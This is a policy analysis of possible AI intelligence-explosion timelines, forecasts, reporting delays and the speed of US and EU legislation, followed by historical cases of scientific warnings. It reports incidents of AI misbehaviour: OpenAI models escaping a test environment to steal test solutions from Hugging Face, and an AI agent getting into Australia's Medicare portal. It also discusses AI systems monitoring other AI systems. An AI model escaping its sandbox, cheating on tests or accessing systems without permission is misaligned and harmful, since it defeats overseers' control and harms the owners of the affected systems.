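Chan and colleagues describe what might happen once AI systems can do all AI research, starting with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

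Whether that workforce would keep speeding up depends on two numbers. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Better software lets a company run more, or more capable, AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort rises in proportion to A. One number, λ (lambda), measures how much extra progress a company gets from extra effort. The other, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find after researchers have used up the easy ones. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

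A^(λ − β)

Economists express the balance between λ and β as r = λ / β. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so that improvements speed up further improvements. If r is below 1, progress fades.

Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values across the fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for software alone, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

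Most of the acceleration comes near the end. The first four doublings take about twelve and a half months, and the next five take less than five months in total. During the first few months after full automation, software would improve at about the pace people are already used to. A legislature that waited for the pace to look alarming could lose more than half of the 17 months. It would do better to watch how much of the research AI systems carry out, since in this model full automation comes before most of the speed-up.

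The data behind r are thin. For two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so they could be too low. The 17 months would begin only when AI can do all the research, and nobody knows when that will be.

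*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Tom Cunningham and co-authors, July 2026) examines an earlier threshold, the point at which AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. It found that productivity gains had not yet reached this level, although Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's later result is consistent with this finding, because a company can double its pace while still adding chips and staff.

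Another possible obstacle is that some tasks resist automation and hold up everything else. A July 2026 paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and others found that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. The paper is theoretical, and there is little evidence on which parts of AI research will be hardest to automate.

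An explosion in AI research could spread to the rest of science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but the paper estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI does as much research as people do, its faster growth makes the total rise sharply.

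This step depends on AI work substituting well for human work in most fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and large physics experiments would speed up much less. Their argument about governments depends on fewer assumptions. If technology moves ten times as fast and people don't, it is as if people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times its old speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At that speed, a regulator's 30-day comment period would span as much progress as ten months does now.

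### When forecasters expect powerful AI

Published dates run from 2027 to 2050, but they refer to very different events. The earliest comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion month by month. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures. OpenAI has set itself a target date, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The website Metaculus pools predictions from the public about a "general AI system". The latest date comes from a panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

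| Source | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project scenario | AI that matches a leading company's best programmers at any coding task, followed by superintelligence | Early 2027, then around the end of that year |
| Todd | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
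| Chan and colleagues, tentative extrapolation | AI that completes research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes several thinking and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

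The panel's definition is by far the hardest to meet. AI could take over AI research, and an explosion could begin, while lawyers or therapists were still better than any machine. Someone could therefore expect the panel's event in 2050 and still believe that an explosion might start in 2028. The date in the last row also assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so, very roughly, the panel's view implies a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

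The definitions explain only part of the gap. Some forecasters extend a trend for a year or two, while others expect the kind of unforeseen obstacles that have delayed most technologies. Recent experience gives some support to both. Cotra's forecast for all of 2026 looked too low within two months. But between February 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date moved from mid-2030 to October 2032, even as measured capabilities rose.

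The range of forecast dates matters more to Congress than any single date. If reasonable people's forecasts run from next year to 2050, officials can't count on a long warning, and they can't assume that the danger will be evident by September 2027.

### Why governments would learn late

All the figures so far describe when a warning sign exists, but officials learn of it later, partly because companies use new models internally before releasing them. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The evidence of a speed-up depends heavily on these models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue, as thezvi concedes, that Anthropic had made one large step with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old pace. The best evidence of acceleration was therefore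 in data that the government had no routine way of seeing.

Warnings can also come late when a company has its own alarm system, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. If capabilities double every four months, they would have nearly doubled in that time.

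Even then the public could not check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to see how fast research is moving inside the companies.

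McCandlish's reason for secrecy is a fair argument against publication, but it hardly applies to a confidential report to a regulator or a congressional committee. Congress could subpoena the uncut version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested, according to thezvi. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Until the law does, officials depend on what each company chooses to measure and when it shares the results.

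Reports of incidents can also take months to reach a government. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the event.

One to three months passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, companies would have to monitor their agents more closely, and the owners of government websites would have to notice intruders themselves.

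Officials also miss more progress during a delay of fixed length as progress speeds up. In the example where the first doubling lasts four months and each later one is 0.8 times as long as the one before, officials who hear nothing for the first four months miss one doubling. If a four-month silence begins after the third doubling instead, the horizon grows more than fourfold before anyone in government knows.

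## How long governments take to act

Once officials know about a danger, they still have to agree on a measure, enact it and put it into effect. Past laws suggest that the time this takes varies widely. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 in a single day. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them.

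### From proposal to effect

A law can pass quickly but change nothing for years, so the table separates when a law was enacted from when it took effect. For the four American emergency laws at the bottom, "in effect" means the day the law first made a practical difference.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | In effect | Proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest | 6 years 7 months |
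| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | About 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Just under 12 months |
| Bank rescue of 2008 | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008, first investments in banks | 38 days |
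| PATRIOT Act | 19 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | Mostly the same day | 37 days |
| CARES Act | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 3 April 2020, first small-business loans | 15 days |
| Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 13 March 1933, banks begin to reopen | 4 days |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Member states and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under it from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. The rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment moved that date to December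 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

EU institutions can move much faster than they did on the AI Act. The Commission proposed a digital Covid certificate for travellers on 17 March 2021, five weeks before it proposed the AI Act, and people could use the certificate across the EU from 1 July. The certificate had one narrow purpose, and governments badly wanted it before the summer holidays. The AI Act covered uses of AI from toys to policing, and no deadline forced negotiators to agree.

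New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it about three months after its introduction. The governor signed it six months later, after negotiating changes, and it applied to developers a year after that. California's SB 53 was faster counted on its own, but California took about 23 months counting from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 required a kill switch, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

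Emergency laws also look faster than they were when the count starts at the proposal of a law. Response time runs from the first sign that officials could recognise, which in most of these cases came well before any proposal. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, 57 days before the CARES Act. The investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, more than six months before the bank rescue. Waves of American bank failures began in late 1930, over two years before Congress passed its emergency banking law in a single day.

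### What the fast laws had in common

All four emergency laws followed harm that members of Congress could see. By early March 1933 most states had closed or restricted their banks, so voters could not withdraw their savings. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Credit markets seized up after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In one week of March 2020, more than three million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits.

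Officials had also done much of the drafting already. Those in Herbert Hoover's outgoing Treasury had made plans that they then helped Franklin Roosevelt's team turn into the banking bill. The Justice Department had wanted several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years. In April 2008, Treasury staff wrote a plan for a banking collapse, called "Break the Glass". The CARES Act had no such plan, but it sent most of its money through existing channels, such as unemployment insurance and government-backed loans.

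In every case the president or his cabinet asked for the law. Such a request removes the threat of a veto and lets legislators who have not studied the subject rely on the government's experts. In 1933 the House debated the banking bill for about forty minutes, and most members never saw a copy. An executive request is even more powerful in Britain, because ministers normally command a majority in the Commons. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later.

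Agreement among party leaders helped, but it was not enough in 2008. President George W. Bush and the leaders of both parties backed the bank rescue, and the House still rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day. Senate leaders added tax breaks and a higher limit on insured deposits, and on 3 October the House passed the new version with 58 more votes in favour. Before the second vote, members had seen what happened when they voted no. If inaction led to an AI takeover, Congress could not correct it with a second vote.

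All four laws mainly spent public money or gave powers to the executive. Congress usually takes longer to impose duties on an industry that opposes them, even after a scandal. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts eight months later. The House had passed a milder bill in April, but the tougher Senate version gained overwhelming support only after the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge fraud in late June. Bush signed the law 35 days later. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the regulation of banks, became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and regulators took over three more years to finish one of its best-known rules, the Volcker rule on banks' own trading.

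Most AI safety proposals look more like Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank than the CARES Act. Emergency powers over AI are a partial exception, because Congress would be authorising an official to act, as it did in the 1933 banking crisis. This is one reason to expect a short emergency bill to pass faster than a full licensing scheme.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Congress set several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 because members knew they were hurrying. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused another power the Act had widened, which let it demand records without a judge's approval.

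### Shocks that produced no law

People remember the laws that Congress passed soon after a shock and forget the bills that died, so an estimate of its speed based only on the four emergency laws will be far too optimistic. A fair estimate would start with a list of shocks and count how many led to a law within a year. Four fast laws would be a success rate of 10 per cent if there were forty comparable shocks and 50 per cent if there were eight, and the laws alone do not show how many there were.

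In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Barack Obama asked for tighter gun laws, and a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote a compromise on background checks for gun buyers. The proposal got 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. After another school shooting, at Uvalde in Texas in May 2022, Congress passed a much narrower gun law in about a month.

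Computer security offers a closer parallel. The credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed in 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million Americans. The following year, Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit records, but it did not pass a general law on how companies must protect data.

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine closed-door forums on AI for senators (Hickok and Rotenberg). The bipartisan group he formed published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and implement safeguards around it (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). The main bills of that period all failed. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens more in both chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills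 to watch*). The number of bills shows that members are interested, but it is a poor guide to whether Congress will pass one.

### Two theories of sudden change

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, aides and lobbyists in Washington during the late 1970s about how subjects reach the top of the government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that mostly run independently. The first is problems that people have noticed, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. The second is proposals, which specialists develop over years whether or not anyone is listening. The third is politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have a proposal ready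 and wait for a window.

This fits the "Break the Glass" plan well. It also fits the work of Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who had a draft of their AI Kill Switch Act before most people had heard of the breach that made it topical. A useful lesson from the theory is to finish the draft before the window opens, because windows close quickly.

American policy on a subject often barely moves for decades and then changes abruptly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. They argued that Congress can pay close attention to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists in committees, agencies and industry. These specialists generally share a view of their subject and change little. Critics break this arrangement by changing how people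 see the subject and taking it to other institutions. In the 1950s, many people associated nuclear power with progress. Its opponents recast it as a danger and took the dispute to courts, state regulators and new congressional committees, and the industry's expansion ended in the 1970s.

In later work, Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in federal spending on different programmes. Most changes were tiny, but very large ones were much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Congress can suddenly do a lot about a subject it has ignored, so three years without a federal AI safety law are weak evidence about whether it will pass one in the fourth.

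Neither theory is much use for predicting when that will happen. In September 2026, an observer could have pointed to a public incident, many proposals and widespread alarm, and concluded that Kingdon's window was open, but Congress passed nothing. A missing political stream could explain this, but it is hard to tell before a vote whether that stream is present, and many people misjudged it after Sandy Hook. Baumgartner and Jones's account describes how often large changes happen but cannot date the next one. Phil Aroneanu's expectation that resistance to AI regulation will break "dramatically" also gives no date. A sudden change might also weaken regulation, if Congress abruptly agreed to override state AI laws and put little in their place.

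### From the Hugging Face breach to December 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with their usual refusals reduced. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

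The breach was alarming, but it did no damage that an ordinary voter would notice. The first signs of danger also came before July. OpenAI had missed several indications weeks before the breach that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical account of 26 August.

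Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and six House members from both parties proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Most people who had a proposal before July still held to it afterward. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, and he said the incident was "precisely why" this was needed.

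Democrats disagreed about AI before the breach. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. It also reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

The next burst of activity came in September, when senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. Josh Hawley's letter had 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to LaCasse. OpenAI lobbied Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, including by emailing a number of offices on 9 September. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People close to those talks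 told the news site Semafor that the senators' main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. If that is right, one man's resignation did more to move these three senators than a real intrusion had seven weeks earlier, which illustrates how hard it is to predict which event will prompt lawmakers to act.

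The same sources considered the bill the only realistic chance of a safety law before the elections. But according to Roll Call, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told reporters on 15 September that he did not see a solution reaching a vote, and several senators said AI regulation had not been discussed in depth at their party's policy lunch that day. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but he sent the House home.

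#### The White House accord and the Senate hearing

The executive branch reached an agreement first. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of six companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that internal and external auditors should assess safety. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves room for regulation later, according to AP.

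The accord could happen so fast because Congress did not have to vote on it, but courts cannot enforce it. The White House called it "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal replied the next day that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord could still do some good if the auditors publish what they find, since legislators would then learn about problems sooner.

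Blumenthal was speaking at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that Hawley chaired. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

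Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage caused by their AI agents. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and he rejected industry proposals to let AI companies cooperate without breaking competition law. Liability appeals to people who doubt the extinction argument, so it may attract votes that a ban cannot. By mid-November, Hawley had a Democratic partner for a liability bill, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But liability deters companies mainly through the fear of a lawsuit, which a company would never face after causing a permanent catastrophe.

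#### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

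This greatly changes who controls the calendar, but has less effect on what can become law. Senate Democrats need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, Democrats need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming no Democrat defects. WGCU's *Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker of the House* (2026) reported that Jeffries devoted most of his remarks to the cost of living on 18 November, the day House Democrats nominated him. AI bills will have to compete for floor time with bills on groceries and housing.

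The new majority then began arguing about which committee should handle AI. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu had led a push for a House select committee, a temporary body for a single subject, with the power to demand documents and testimony. Jeffries seemed open to this in September and did not rule it out in October. In November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

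In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI and withheld his vote in the leadership race while he pressed both candidates to adopt the idea. Chris Van Hollen supported it but lost the race on 1 December to Schumer, who had not said whether he did. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse it either, according to WFTV. Cruz said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

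A select committee could save time by putting one group in charge of a subject that at least four committees now handle. But hiring staff and settling its jurisdiction could take several months, and its bills might still have to go through the old committees. If the new leaders want a law in 2027, they would probably do better to assign a finished draft to an existing committee in January and set up the select committee at the same time.

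#### Where things stood on 4 December

By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had enacted no AI safety law in response to the breach. AP found no consensus on the main provisions of such a law. Sanders had said that week AI development should count as a national emergency.

Members had done some useful preparation. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and report to the rest of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. This would partly fill the largest gap in the emergency-power bills, none of which has a trigger for recursive self-improvement. However, her Republican co-author,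 Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes, so the improved bill may have lost the bipartisan support that made the original promising.

The AI measure closest to passing would protect households from the energy costs of data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a broader bill that included it, according to Crowell & Moring. Members of both parties were also trying to attach limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often use it to pass small measures without a separate debate.

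Lawmakers had plenty of draft AI bills but lacked the other conditions present for the four emergency laws. The harm was modest, the president opposed regulation and the leaders disagreed. A more harmful incident could put pressure on the president and the leaders. Until one happens, the record of laws on private industry suggests that a response would take eight months to two years, and many bills never pass.

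### Executive, state and federal speed

Executive action under existing law is the fastest route. Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, according to Rep. Lieu's office, which called the method awkward.

A case from November shows that the executive branch can act quickly but does not always do so. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of working for China. The Commerce Department restricted American exports to Megaspeed 25 days later. Its agents had already spent months investigating the company for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce had imposed no such restriction in roughly the year before the story was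 published.

Executive measures are also easy to hide and reverse. In August 2026 the White House gave a few companies an outline of its voluntary system for reviewing new models. By 10 September it had not published the details, and one organisation had gone to court to get them, according to LaCasse. A president can cancel a predecessor's order on his first day in office, as Trump did with Joe Biden's.

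One party controls both the legislature and the governor's office in California and in New York, so opponents have fewer chances to stop a bill there. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and more AI laws will probably follow. State laws do not always take effect quickly, though. Newsom had signed two further AI safety bills by September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess new models. Under AB 1405, it has until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. States also have no army or intelligence service and cannot negotiate with China, and Congress could override their laws.

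Congress is the slowest of the three on ordinary business, but only Congress can, for example, fund a national inspectorate or give an official power over every developer in the country. The measures that could arrive soonest are generally the narrowest or the easiest to undo.

### What fits a warning of 6, 12 or 24 months

The table sorts measures by whether a government starting from scratch could have them working before the warning time runs out, assuming officials recognise the sign on the first day. The measures in the middle column need most of the favourable conditions that the four emergency laws had.

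| Warning time | Realistic | Possible if leaders and the president agree | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Orders under existing law; voluntary agreements with developers | A short emergency power that someone has already drafted | Almost anything that needs new agency rules |
| 12 months | A state disclosure law at the pace of SB 53 | A federal law with precise duties and its own start date | The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers, which need about 18 months after enactment |
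| 24 months | A state law at the pace of RAISE; a federal law at the pace of Sarbanes-Oxley, with simple rules | Outside verifiers, if Congress passes the law in the first six months | A general AI law at the pace of the EU's |

Officials will rarely recognise a danger on the first day. After an AI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the government waited roughly three months for a report. A three-month delay would cut a six-month warning to three months, leaving time for little more than an order under existing law. It would cut a 12-month warning to nine months, less than the almost 12 months that SB 53 needed.

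A law already in force when the warning sign appears changes these results more than anything Congress could do afterward. If that law included an emergency power, even a few weeks' warning could be enough time to suspend a model.

Hinton's one-year deadline leaves less time than a 12-month warning given now would, because eleven weeks of his year had passed by 4 December. If the new Congress started work on a federal law when it meets on 3 January and moved at the pace of Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill would reach the president in early September 2027, about two weeks before his deadline.

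## What happened when scientists warned governments about earlier technologies

Congress passed its emergency laws after the damage had begun. Hinton wants it to act earlier, as other scientists have asked governments to do. Historians know a good deal about five such warnings, which concerned nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, the gases that damage the ozone layer, climate change and the year-2000 computer fault. These cases show how officials responded and how long they took, but not how often warnings succeed, because all five are famous.

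### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms can split. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, particles that can split more atoms, so a chain reaction seemed possible. Nobody knew whether it would work in practice, or whether a bomb would be small enough to carry. Enrico Fermi, who was running experiments at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 1999).

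According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, scientists first approached the Army and Navy, which gave them no money. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working with Fermi, then helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that Germany might be working on uranium and asked for a supply of uranium ore, help with funding, and someone to keep the government in touch with physicists.

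Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he had waited for a meeting because he feared Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand the letter. Gosling instead attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

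A new Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days after Sachs's first visit. By 1 November it had recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000.

After this quick start, the work made little progress for well over a year. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who took charge of the government's military research in June 1940, barred foreign-born scientists from the committee for security reasons, so Szilard could not join. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 gave Bush little reason to expect a bomb soon.

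In July 1941 Bush saw a draft report by a British group called the MAUD Committee. The report estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt in October, and an American review confirmed their main points. Roosevelt sent back his approval on 19 January 1942, almost two and a half years after Einstein signed the letter. That December, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for at least $315 million, more than 50,000 times the first payment.

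Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Gosling treats Roosevelt's response in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks little might have changed without it, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission and the main push came from Britain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace did for the institute with AI in mind. She similarly concluded that the 1939 committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

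The British estimates of weight, delivery and timing seem to have influenced officials more than Einstein's fame did. But by then Germany had conquered much of Europe and the United States was close to war, so the same estimates might have had much less effect in 1939.

The warning also helped start a weapons programme, though rival German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known they would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. Szilard had also tried to slow the race by persuading physicists to keep sensitive results secret. That effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper. According to MIRI, the paper's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

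#### The scientists and the 1946 Act

Congress began to debate the control of atomic energy after the bombing of Hiroshima. On 3 October 1945, President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. Many scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the bill would leave the military in control of research and make researchers who broke security rules liable to ten years in prison. Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable.

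The scientists' lobbying slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December 1945 that put a civilian commission in charge. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The scientists succeeded on a fairly narrow question. Legislators already accepted that the bomb was dangerous, and no private industry stood to lose business. The scientists had less success before Hiroshima. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilard and others failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco is not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect such decisions, but accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved. The 1946 campaign fits that weaker claim, since the scientists gained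 time by fighting a particular bill while Congress was considering it.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to other genes and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues. This account comes from Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed.

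Two years later, scientists at a conference learned that a newly discovered enzyme made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls fears of new plagues, changes to human evolution and irreversible damage to the environment. But recombinant DNA had not hurt anyone, and biologists could not measure the danger without doing some of the experiments that worried them.

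On 18 July 1974, Berg's committee released a letter with four requests:

- Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment. One added antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that lacked them, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.
- They should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
- The NIH should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
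- Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

The first request needed no law, because the committee was asking other scientists to stop. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had made the technique practical, also decided to sign it.

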